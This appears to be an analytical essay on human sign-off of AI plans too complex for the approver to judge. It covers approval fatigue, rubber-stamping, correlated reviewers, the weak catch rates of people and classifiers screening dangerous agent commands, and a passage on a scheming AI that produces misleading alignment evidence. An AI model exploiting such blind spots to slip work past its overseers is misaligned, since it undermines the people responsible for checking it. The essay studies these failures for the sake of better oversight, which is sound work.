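# Human approval of AI plans and outputs too complex for the approver to evaluate

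## What a person's approval of AI work is for

Organisations that use AI often require a person to approve the AI's work before it takes effect. The work may be software, a business plan, an engineering design or a scientific claim, and the AI may know much more about the subject than the approver. The value of the approval depends first on what people want from it.

Suppose an insurance company wants to migrate its customer records from an old database to a new one. An AI system has written a 140-page plan with a two-page summary, and the engineers will not start until the head of the customer department approves it. She understands from the summary that the move will take a weekend, that customers will be unable to log in on the Saturday, and that the engineers can restore the old database within an hour if something goes wrong. But she cannot follow the full plan, and a step on page 87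 that converts policy dates to a new format drops every policy without an end date, without warning. She reads the summary twice, asks a sensible question about the Saturday, and approves the plan.

The manager is the approver, the person who must agree before anyone uses the AI's output. The company is the principal, the person or body whose goals the AI serves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as editing files or sending messages, as well as producing text. The review distinguishes the approver from the principal and also includes people who are affected without having delegated anything, in this case the policyholders.

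An approval step is the point at which the work stops and waits for a person. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare it to a gate, because the process produces nothing without the human's contribution. With a veto, the person is instead a switch, because the process runs by default and she can interrupt it. On their account, a compulsory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes. This strictness is useful because it means that an approval step establishes a person's place in the causal chain but not, by itself, whether she judged anything. They argue that someone who has to click "approve" every time, and does so without real judgement, does not become an overseer by clicking.

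### Three jobs

In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers who require human involvement rarely state what they want the human to do, so nobody can tell whether the human helped. They list nine possible roles, some of which, such as preserving jobs or slowing things down, have little to do with the quality of the decision. The most important purposes of approving AI work are catching errors, authorising the act, and telling the AI what the principal wants. These roughly match the three traditions that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find behind the phrase "human in the loop". In the aviation tradition, the human prevents harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises a grave act, and in machine learning, the human's reactions help to train the system.

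Most people think of approval as a way to catch errors. The approver compares the output with what it should be and rejects it if it is bad. Crootof and colleagues describe a system at Michigan's unemployment agency that, without any human involvement, accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds if they failed to respond. A later audit found that 93 per cent of those determinations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent of the accusations were wrong. The comparison is rough, since the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But even if the reviewers account for the whole difference, nearly half of the accusations they looked at were still false.

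Approval also authorises work, whether or not the plan is good. The manager's click gave the engineers permission to touch the customer records, which they didn't have before. If the board later wants to know who made the decision, it can identify the manager.

Her question about the Saturday was part of telling the AI what the principal wants. If she had insisted that customers must be able to log in on Saturdays, because that is when they file their claims, the AI could have rebuilt the plan around a preference it perhaps had no other way of learning. She can do this better than any database engineer, and she does not need page 87 to do it.

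Approvals can also influence a system more slowly, when developers collect them and train later versions on the outputs that users accepted. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a possible feedback loop here, though they do not measure it. A tired approver accepts fluent reasons quickly, and if the developer counts that as a success, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without bad intent if the developer measures approval but wants correct work that somebody has examined. An approval also doesn't show which parts of the work the approver examined. The manager's click covers the faulty date conversion along with everything else, so a developer who reads the record cannot tell whether the manager wanted that step or never saw it.

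### Consent without inspection

For decades, patients have given approvals that authorise treatment without catching errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how, over the twentieth century, the requirement of informed consent replaced an ethos in which the doctor knew best. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argue that "informed consent" has come to have two quite different meanings.

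One kind of approval is autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it when she intentionally authorises a professional to go ahead, with substantial understanding and substantially free from the control of others. A patient who merely yields to a doctor's order has assented but has not authorised anything. Authorising an act means taking responsibility for it and giving someone else one's own authority to carry it out, and the patient must understand that she is doing this.

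The other is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of the hospital or the court. Faden and Beauchamp show that either can occur without the other. They imagine a nineteen-year-old who has long expected to give her twin sister a kidney, talks it through with the transplant team and agrees. Her authorisation is autonomous, but it has no legal effect in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Conversely, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form is valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient did not. Health professionals called collecting such signatures "consenting the patient".

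The manager's click is at least effective consent, because the company's rules require the department head's approval and the log records that she gave it. Whether she also authorised the migration in the fuller sense depends on what she understood. She probably didn't if she thought the click was a formality, or believed that reading the summary amounted to checking the plan. But suppose she knew that she could not judge the 140 pages, that migrations sometimes lose data, that delay would cost money too, and that she would have to answer for the decision. Then her approval looks like a full authorisation, even though it leaves the faulty step on page 87 uncorrected. Faden and Beauchamp allow for something close to this kind of authorisation, since on their account a patient can autonomously authorise a physician to make all the decisions about treatment.

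Even fully informed consent does not check a surgeon's technique. A patient can authorise an operation knowing its purpose, its failure rate and the alternatives, yet be unable to notice that the surgeon has planned the wrong incision. Hospitals rely on licensing and other doctors to guard against such errors. Faden and Beauchamp propose that, other things equal, the better of two sets of consent rules produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and accepts fewer signatures that meet the formal requirements without being autonomous. Surgical errors are not part of this test and do not need to be, because the main moral reason for requiring consent is respect for the patient's own choices.

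Human approval of AI work is usually required for a different reason than medical consent. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) notes that people frequently invoke a human in the loop as a safeguard for safety and accountability, and argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control. A company that copies the form of medical consent and relies on it as an inspection has left out the people who do the inspecting in a hospital. The risk also no longer falls on the person who signs, since the manager's approval affects other people's insurance, whereas a patient consents to treatment of her own body.

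*Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* defends the claim in its title against Faden and Beauchamp. It also reports the charge that informed consent is a legal fiction, because the law treats anyone who has validly consented as having been autonomous, whether or not she was. The charge applies fairly well to AI approvals. A log entry with the manager's name is worth keeping mainly because later readers take it to mean that somebody judged the plan, and if the rules count any click as valid, some of those readers will be wrong. Crootof and colleagues describe "stand-in" roles, in which a human serves as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, and they suspect that many humans in the loop are there for this reason. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) disagrees with Faden and Beauchamp on another point, denying that valid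 consent in clinical research has to be autonomous authorisation. Such a view might help settle whether the manager's approval binds her, but it would not reveal the missing policies.

### Not looking, and not being able to tell

A rubber-stamp approval is one that the approver would have given whether the output was good or bad. It results either from inattention, when the approver could judge the output but does not examine it, or from incapacity, when the approver examines the output but cannot tell whether it is good.

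The manager is unable to evaluate the 140 pages. A database engineer who had to approve thirty such plans a day could find the date error within ten minutes of opening the file, but he might never open it. Both would click to approve, and the two log entries would look the same. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether each approver would find the error if given a free afternoon and a bonus for finding it. The engineer would, and the manager would not.

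Incapacity in this sense is specific to a task and doesn't reflect a person's general ability. Faden and Beauchamp make the same point about patients. When somebody calls a person incompetent, they say, the proper reply is "incompetent to do what?", and the answer can differ from one procedure to the next. The manager can judge whether a Saturday without logins is acceptable, but she can't judge the date conversion.

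The distinction matters because a remedy for one cause may not affect the other. Mitchell and colleagues list many measures for keeping approvers effective. Several address attention, such as enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and splitting long watches among several people. Others address expertise, such as assigning oversight to people who can evaluate the output and having them practise the underlying work without AI so that they keep that ability. Breaks would not help the manager, who was already alert, and giving the engineer's thirty plans to an even better engineer would do little if the deadline stayed the same.

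Some of the proposed measurements don't clearly distinguish between the two causes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less and less time while approving just as much. This would flag the engineer but not the manager, who spent an hour carefully reviewing the plan. They also suggest planting known errors in the AI's output and giving an approver who misses one a break, a rotation or retraining. Planted errors are a good test of whether the check works at all. But both approvers would miss them, and the person running the test would still have to find out why before choosing a response.

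Failing to read work and being unable to evaluate it can also reinforce each other. An approver who has learned that careful reading doesn't help her has a reason to stop reading. Conversely, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise automation for long enough lose the skill they need to supervise it, so years of approving work without reading it leave them unable to evaluate it. Their position paper relies partly on workers' own reports, but the worry long predates AI agents. They take it from Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more a system can do, the less ready its operator is to step in, which she called an irony of automation.

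Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence that it is wrong. It doesn't fit neatly under either cause. For example, the engineer might open the file, see that the new database would hold four thousand fewer policies than the old one, and assume the AI had a good reason. He has looked at the work and knows enough to object, but he goes along with it anyway.

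Deference is accepting a claim because of who makes it, without judging the grounds for it. Most people reasonably defer to their pharmacist, for example. The engineer can read the plan instead of deferring, but the manager can only defer, guess, or find someone else who can read it. If she defers, her approval is justified only if the AI deserves her trust in this kind of task.

Honesty would not settle that. An honest AI, as meant here, asserts only what it believes and does not try to mislead, but it can still be mistaken or leave things out. The system in the manager's story may have believed every line of its summary and omitted the date conversion because 140 pages cannot fit into two. Zhu and Cai call a result "verifiable" only if people can check it by evidence outside the model's own account, and the manager had only that account.

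### Where people approve AI work today

The most common approvals are small. An agent working on someone's computer shows a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file, then waits for a keystroke. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who answer so many of these prompts that they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Staying alert would help little, though, if the user had no idea what the command does. In plan review, the manager's situation, the approver reads what the agent intends to do before it begins. She doesn't have to judge every step separately, but she has to predict from a description how the whole plan will turn out.

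In code review, one programmer reads another's changes before they become part of the product. The practice is older than AI, and many teams now apply it to changes that an AI wrote. In scientific review, referees and colleagues decide whether a result is credible, but even a willing specialist may be unable to judge a long machine-written proof. Authorisation matters most in legal sign-off, because a court or a client wants a named person to hold responsible, and in some settings the law itself requires human oversight. A lawyer who signs a brief that an AI drafted can usually check whether the cases in it exist, but may not do so if the filing is due within hours.

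## How much safety an approval adds

A doctor who orders a blood test needs to know how far the result should change her mind about whether the patient is ill. An approval raises the same problem. The output is either good or bad, the approver either accepts or rejects it, and two numbers describe how well she tells good from bad. Her catch rate, s, is the share of bad outputs that she rejects. Her false-alarm rate, f, is the share of good outputs that she rejects. (An output counts as bad here if the principal would be better off not using it.)

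Suppose a share q of the AI's outputs are bad. Before anyone looks at them, the odds that a particular output is bad are q to 1 − q. The approver lets through a fraction 1 − s of the bad outputs and a fraction 1 − f of the good ones, so among the outputs she has approved the odds are q(1 − s) to (1 − q)(1 − f). In other words:

odds after approval = odds before approval × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Medical statisticians use the same formula for a negative test result. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, call the multiplier the negative likelihood ratio and calculate it for heavy smoking as a sign of obstructive airway disease. In their example, 28.4 per cent of patients with the disease had smoked at least the equivalent of a pack a day for forty years, compared with 1.4 per cent of patients without it. Learning that a patient has smoked less than that multiplies the odds of disease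 by 0.73, which is only mildly reassuring. Deeks and Altman regard a ratio below 0.1 as strong evidence for ruling out a disease in most circumstances.

If s equals f, the multiplier is 1 and an approval doesn't change the probability that the plan is sound. This is true of an approver who accepts everything, since both rates are zero. It is also true of one who decides by tossing a coin, since both rates are 0.5, even though she looks much stricter. If s is lower than f, an approval is evidence that the plan is faulty. This could happen if faulty plans read more smoothly than sound ones because they leave out the awkward parts.

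Two figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, allow a rough calculation for coding agents. In a controlled study, paid testers rejected a clearly dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time. In ordinary use, people reject 3 per cent of the permission prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With s = 0.136 and f = 0.03, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89, which lowers them by about 11 per cent. If ten in every thousand commands are dangerous, a little under nine in every thousand approved commands are dangerous. A rejection would be more informative, since it multiplies the odds by 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5, but nearly all the rejected commands would still be harmless, because nearly all commands are.

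These numbers are only an illustration, because they come from different populations. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, while the users were working on their own projects and may have been more careful, or more tired. The calculation also treats every ordinary rejection as a false alarm, though some of those commands must have deserved rejection. This barely affects the odds, which would fall by 13.6 per cent instead of 11 if f were zero. With f at 0.03, the approver would have to catch about 90 per cent of the dangerous commands for an approval to meet Deeks and Altman's threshold for strong evidence.

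### When a review costs more than it saves

Approval can be worth requiring even when it is only weak evidence of safety. If a bad output would be disastrous, catching one in seven such outputs may justify a lot of effort.

Compare a company that uses every output with one that has an approver. The results differ only when she rejects something. A fraction q·s of all outputs are bad ones that she rejects, and each of these rejections saves the company a loss L. A fraction (1 − q)·f are good ones that she rejects, and each of these costs the company a gain G. Every review also costs c, whatever the verdict. The average value of the approval step, per output, is therefore:

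V = q·s·L − (1 − q)·f·G − c

Calculations of this kind are much older than AI. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published one in *Science* in 1884, in a note called *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. A radiotherapy paper, *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, restates his formula as the total profit from true positives minus the total loss from false positives, divided by the number of cases. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) use expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures.

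Suppose a bad output costs 1,000, a good one is worth 10, and review is free. These values are invented to show how V behaves. The approver's catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same as before.

| Share of bad outputs (q) | Losses averted (q·s·L) | Gains forgone ((1 − q)·f·G) | Value of the step (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.36 | 0.30 | +1.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.30 | −0.16 |

The approver is equally good in both rows, but in the second she does more harm than good because the AI has improved. When one output in a hundred is bad, she rejects about 22 good outputs for every bad one she rejects. When one in a thousand is bad, she rejects about 220, and with these values the loss averted by rejecting a bad output offsets the loss from rejecting only 100 good ones. She breaks even when about one output in 450 is bad. The company is still much better off with the better AI, since its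 expected loss without any review has fallen from 10 to 1 per output, but it would do slightly better still without the approver.

This result depends on L and G, and both can easily change. If the AI can revise a rejected plan and submit it again an hour later, the company loses an hour but keeps most of the gain. With G at 1 instead of 10, V at q = 0.001 is about +0.11, and the approver is worth having again. Companies may also give a better AI bigger jobs. If bad outputs become ten times rarer but each does ten times the damage, the approver is worth about as much as before. The false-alarm rate matters more here than it did for the odds. If only a tenth of the rejections in ordinary use were mistakes, V at q = 0.001 would again be about +0.11.

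L also includes only the loss that a rejection would prevent, which may be less than the damage the output would do. Zhu and Cai point out that if an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks for approval, the person has only been notified and has no control. Rejecting the action at that stage prevents no loss, however good the approver's judgement is.

In practice, review also costs money. If the units are dollars and the approver's time costs 60 dollars an hour, the +1.06 in the first row pays for about a minute of reading per output. Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. An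 organisation that chose between them on accuracy alone might pay for about a third more review.

The same calculation can help decide whether a machine should replace the approver. Anthropic reports that its classifier, which screens commands before the agent runs them, blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, far better than 13.6 per cent. But Sheridan and Parasuraman's calculation also requires both candidates' false-alarm rates, and Anthropic's article doesn't give one for the classifier. With the invented values and one dangerous command in a thousand, the classifier would be worth having if it blocked fewer than about 9 per cent of harmless commands. It might well meet that condition, but we can't tell from the catch rate alone.

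So far s has been fixed, but an approver who faces more requests may catch a smaller share of the bad ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. A program scores 125 possible actions of a coding agent for risk and sends the riskier ones to the reviewer, who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, his reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 per cent. If he tires after 25 reviews, the safest policy is to send him 64 per cent of the actions, which lets 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending him everything lets 57 per cent through.

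Turan is clear that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and was not observed in people. Anthropic's testers provide some support for the direction, since they caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Even their early rate was far below the perfect detection that Turan assumes at the start. At 5 per cent, with f still at 0.03, an approval lowers the odds of danger by only about 2 per cent. If attention does decline like this, a request to approve something harmless takes up the approver's time and also makes them less likely to catch the next dangerous action. Both effects belong in c.

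### When the approver has only the AI's account

The manager in the migration example could judge only the summary, so her catch rate depends on whether summaries of bad plans look different from summaries of good ones.

Suppose ten of a hundred such plans are bad. Four of the bad plans have summaries that mention the problem, and she rejects those four. The other six have summaries that look just like those of the good plans, so she approves them along with the ninety good ones. She catches 40 per cent of the bad plans and rejects no good ones, so her approval multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by 0.6. This is useful to a board member who hasn't seen the summaries. But a board member who has read a plan's summary and noticed no problem learns nothing more from her approval, because he already knew that the plan was one of the 96 with clean summaries and that six of those are bad.

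The same holds for any approver whose verdict depends only on the AI's account. Two outputs with identical accounts must then have the same chance of approval, even if one is good and the other is bad. Among outputs that share an account, s equals f, so the multiplier is 1. If the manager is better than the board member at seeing what a summary implies for the business, her verdict can still help him, but she can't learn more from the summary than it contains.

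This limit no longer applies when the manager has information from outside the AI's account. She might remember that the AI's last three summaries left out steps that later failed. Or she might ask an engineer to run the migration on a copy and count the policies before and after, which would have exposed the step on page 87. Asking the AI a follow-up question changes less, because the answer only adds to the AI's account, but it can still help if good and bad plans would produce different answers.

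Evidence from outside the AI's account helps an approver only if it would look different when the work is defective. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at detecting defects varied substantially. A test that passes whether or not a defect is present has a multiplier of 1 for that defect, no matter how many times it is run.

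### Adding more approvers

An organisation worried about a weak check may add a second approver. If two approvers with the rates from the coding example judged independently, and the company used only outputs that both approved, the odds that an output it used was bad would fall by about 21 per cent. Requiring approval from ten independent approvers would lower those odds by about 69 per cent, but would also block about 26 per cent of the good outputs.

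These figures depend entirely on independence. If ten managers read the same two-page summary, one may notice a sentence that another skimmed, so ten readers can do better than one, but together they cannot do better than a single perfect reader of that summary. None of them can see the date conversion, so the policies stay missing whether one manager signs the plan or all ten do.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses the similar problem of how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger group. As *Testimonial Norms* summarises his argument, agreement among more experts does not always provide more evidence, because experts who rely on common information may make highly correlated judgements. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger group is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument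 is true in general. His doubt partly applies to approvals. A second approver who signs without checking the plan, because she knows the first is careful, tells the board something about the first approver but nothing about page 87.

Anthropic's study gives an idea of how often two checks can miss the same commands. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' verdicts had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. They caught 6. A person reviewing what the classifier let through would thus have caught about 5 per cent of the dangerous commands that reached her, not 13.6 per cent. Six is a small number, but it makes sense that a command that looks harmless enough to pass one check will often pass the other.

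Giving each reviewer separate access to good evidence doesn't guarantee separate checks either. In *Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simulated flight task. An automated aid announced events and told the participants what to do, but it sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. The participants knew that the gauges and the map were always right. The second member of each pair had arithmetic problems to solve but was also told to help watch for events. The pairs did no better than the individuals. On average, both groups followed more than three of the aid's six wrong instructions. A journal version of the experiment appeared in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*. Two students on a simulator are very different from two engineers reviewing a plan, but the experiment is a reason not to treat two people's chances of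 catching an error as independent just because both were present.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Organisations can easily count approvals, but the count alone doesn't show how well people review. The share of outputs that an approver rejects is q·s + (1 − q)·f, which depends on three unknown quantities: the share of outputs that are bad (q), the share of bad outputs the approver rejects (s), and the share of good outputs the approver rejects (f). Suppose that 3 per cent of outputs are bad. An approver who catches every bad output and raises no false alarms will approve 97 per cent, and so will an approver who rejects 3 per cent at random without reading anything.

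The 97 per cent approval rate among Anthropic's users is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands they are asked to approve are probably safe and routine. Anthropic grants this but still takes the rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent, which is more than the real users do. The testers who approved a plainly dangerous command are better evidence of inattention. Anthropic's finding that users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see is hard to interpret for the same reason. Users may be catching mistakes or telling the agent that they wanted something else.

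The quality of the work that gets through is no better a guide, because it depends heavily on the quality of what came in. The share of Michigan's fraud accusations that were false fell from 93 to 44 per cent. If reviewers account for the whole fall, they cut the odds that an accusation was false by about 94 per cent, which Deeks and Altman would call strong evidence. Yet 44 per cent were still false because the system was so bad to begin with. Approving everything from an excellent AI without checking it would give much better results. *Looks Fine to Me* likewise concludes that neither activity, confidence nor a correct final result shows by itself whether a person is really overseeing an agent. Zhu and Cai want evaluations of oversight to measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery, rather than whether there is an approval button.

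To estimate s and f, an organisation needs someone better placed than the approver to judge a random sample of both approved and rejected outputs. Most organisations hear about a bad approval only when something breaks, and they may never learn that a rejected plan would have worked. The sample also has to be large. If one output in a thousand is bad, an auditor who examines a thousand approved outputs will find about one bad one, far too few to estimate a catch rate. An organisation can use a smaller sample if it plants known errors, provided they resemble the errors the AI makes.

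The auditors must also agree on what counts as bad. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of different reviewers. It labeled 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one. People may disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers. When auditors do disagree, the same approver can have a high catch rate by one auditor's standard and a low one by another's.

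Finally, a single catch rate can be misleading if it combines different kinds of error. The manager would probably reject most plans that locked customers out on a day when they file claims, but she would approve every plan with a faulty date conversion. The average of the two catch rates might look respectable. An organisation that wants to know whether she protects the policyholders' records needs her catch rate for data errors alone, which is close to zero.

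## When checking is easier than producing, and when it is not

Some work is far easier to check than the manager's migration plan. For some problems, a laptop needs only a split second to check an answer that no computer could find.

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the standard example of an answer that is easier to check than to find. Someone multiplies two prime numbers of a thousand digits each and publishes only the product. Recovering the two primes is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that. But anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying the two numbers and comparing the result with the published product. By hand, finding two primes whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, while checking 89 × 97 takes less than a minute.

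This check is easy partly because the answer is short evidence of its own correctness, which computer scientists call a certificate. The criterion is also exact, since the product either equals the published number or doesn't. The checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the primes or whether the finder is honest.

Yes-or-no questions belong to a class called NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that finding an answer to some of these questions is far harder than checking one, although nobody has proved it. This offers only limited support for human approval, because NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check.

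Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives more everyday examples, such as sudoku puzzles and the code behind a website like Instagram. Engineers need years to write that code, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Other properties of the same code are harder to check. Using the site won't show whether it stores passwords safely, since a site that leaks them can look exactly the same.

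A single example can show that a plan has a serious flaw. An engineer could point to page 87 and run the date conversion on a policy without an end date. Showing that the plan has no serious flaw is harder, because the claim covers every page, every combination of pages and every circumstance the plan might meet, and people may disagree about what counts as serious. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike notes that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a large body of code but can judge much more easily whether a bug is real once a model has pointed it out. If the model points out nothing, however, the programmer still doesn't know whether the code has no bugs or the model missed them too.

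Some claims about every case have short proofs that are easy to check. Nobody can measure every triangle, but a few lines of geometry prove that the angles of any flat triangle add up to 180 degrees. The proof works because "triangle" and "angle" have exact definitions. Testing cases one by one can rarely prove such a claim. For example, a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

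Producing can even be easier than checking. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop. An approver can sensibly send back any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. She can do the same with plans if a simpler plan would do the job. But she will only send back work that looks doubtful to her, and the manager's plan looked fine.

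### Reading a tenth of a plan

Suppose a plan has 200 parts, exactly one of which is bad, and a competent reviewer has time to read only 20, chosen at random. She has a 10 per cent chance of reading the bad part, and a lower chance of catching it if she sometimes fails to recognise a bad part when she reads it.

Other flaws come from a conflict between two parts that are each fine on their own. One step of a migration plan might have the engineers erase the old backups once the new database passes its tests. A much later step might rely on those backups to restore the old database within an hour. The reviewer has to read both steps to notice the conflict. The 200 parts form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, and the 20 parts she reads form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190. Her chance of having read both steps is therefore 190/19,900, or just under 1 per cent. If a flaw involves three parts, her chance of having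 read all three is under 0.1 per cent.

If she raises no false alarms, her approval lowers the odds that the plan contains a single bad part by at most 10 per cent and the odds of a flawed pair by at most about 1 per cent.

Reading more parts improves her chances only slowly. She must read 142 of the 200 parts to have an even chance of reading both halves of a flawed pair, and 190 to have a 90 per cent chance. Even then, she may not think to compare the two. At a minute each, reading all the parts takes a little over three hours, but comparing all the pairs would take about 330 hours, or eight working weeks.

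A good engineer would go straight to the steps that delete or convert data instead of picking pages at random, using knowledge that the manager lacks. If she correctly narrows the danger to 40 parts and reads 20 of them, she has a 50 per cent chance of reading a single bad part and a 24 per cent chance of reading both halves of a flawed pair.

Sampling is also much better at catching general carelessness than a rare mistake. If ten of the 200 parts are bad, the reviewer has about a 66 per cent chance of reading at least one of them. If the AI improves and only one part is bad, the same review is much less likely to find it.

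### Proofs, programs, designs and strategies

Size is one of five things that can make work hard to check. The table compares four kinds of work on each. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

| Obstacle | Proof | Program | Engineering design | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Can be long, but readers can share out the steps | Often very long, but computers can run many tests | Long, with many standard parts | Often short, with many unstated assumptions |
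| Interaction between parts | Only through the stated logic | Through shared data and timing | Through load, heat and vibration | Through almost anything, including rivals' reactions |
| Background knowledge | Definitions and earlier theorems | The language and the connected systems | Physics and materials | Markets, politics and people |
| Criterion | Exact | Exact where someone has written a specification | Largely agreed, through codes and limits | Often in dispute |
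| Wait for results | None | Usually short, but rare failures may take years | Short for a prototype, decades for wear | Years, often with only one attempt |

Proofs are the easiest work to divide among checkers. If every step follows from earlier ones, the whole proof is correct, so 200 mathematicians could each check one step without meeting. A computer can also check the steps if someone writes the proof in a formal language. Checking a migration plan this way would reveal much less, because sound parts can add up to an unsound plan. Programmers reduce this problem by building software from modules that exchange data only in agreed ways. Strategists usually can't, because a price cut, a hiring freeze and a competitor's response all affect one another.

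Separate pieces of evidence can interact too. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). All ten might rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, so an error in that theory would undermine all of them.

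A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the system has a 50 per cent chance of scheming, and a system that isn't scheming always produces ten favourable papers. If each paper from a scheming system independently had a 50 per cent chance of being favourable, ten favourable papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 per cent. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would always produce favourable papers, the probability of scheming after ten favourable papers is about 9 per cent. A reviewer could check each paper thoroughly, find no mistakes, and still underestimate the probability of scheming by a factor of more than 90.

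The approver may also lack knowledge that the work relies on. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives the example of showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. Even if the design were correct, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine exploits laws of physics they don't know. Giving them more time or dividing the pages among them wouldn't help much.

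However, they could still build the machine and feel the air. Missing knowledge hinders inspection more than it hinders a trial, but a trial reveals only the effects that people know to look for and wait long enough to see. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbon gases for refrigerators around 1930 because the gases seemed very safe, and any household could confirm that the food stayed cold. Chemists first warned in the 1970s that these gases could damage the ozone layer.

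Sometimes the approver has no criterion to apply. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can verify success and reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear standards. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like. Approval is unreliable for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about how a system will behave in untested situations.

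A buyer's own preferences can be just as hard to write down. In the discussion under Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one commenter wants to know which refrigerator would be best by his own long-term values. He can't state a test for that, and he couldn't check a supposed proof of the answer because he wouldn't know whether it described his values correctly. He has a similar problem with code from a contractor. Software can check a program against a formal specification, but in his experience, specifying exactly what he wants takes at least as much work as writing the program.

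Delay is the last obstacle, and it is worst for strategies. Suppose a good planner's strategies succeed 60 per cent of the time and a bad planner's 40 per cent, because luck matters a lot. One success multiplies the odds that the planner is bad by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Six successes in a row bring the multiplier below 0.1, the level that Deeks and Altman regard as strong evidence. If each strategy takes five years and the company tries one at a time, six successes take thirty years. By then the company would probably have replaced the planner, particularly if the planner is an AI model.

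Even after a clear failure, people may not know which approval was wrong. The same commenter describes an expensive product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If he builds one component and the product fails after launch, he can't tell whether his part was to blame without a long and costly investigation. An approver in his position would get very little feedback to learn from. Engineering designs can have this problem too, but engineers can often test a component alone, or bend a beam a million times in a laboratory instead of waiting decades for it to wear out. A company can't test a plan against five years of competition in the same way.

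### The dispute over decisive plans

Yudkowsky's air conditioner example is part of a wider argument about AI much more capable than people. What he calls a pivotal act is, roughly, one big enough to stop anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. He denies that people could check an AI's plan for such an act before carrying it out.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI smarter than people in some domain will consider options they can't foresee. Its outputs also pass through the real world, which is huge and partly unknown, before they have their main effects. And if people can't already do what the AI plans to do, the plan must depend on knowledge they lack, so they can't work out all its results. He concludes that an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than people in that domain.

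The step about knowledge doesn't work for every kind of output. The AI also knows the two prime factors when people don't, but people can check them easily because they don't have to predict any effects in the world. A pivotal act consists almost entirely of effects that the checker would need to predict. So the argument is strongest for large plans that nobody can try out first, and much weaker if people can test the plan in stages. It also sets a high standard, since an approver may not need to foresee every result of a plan to know that it is better than the alternatives.

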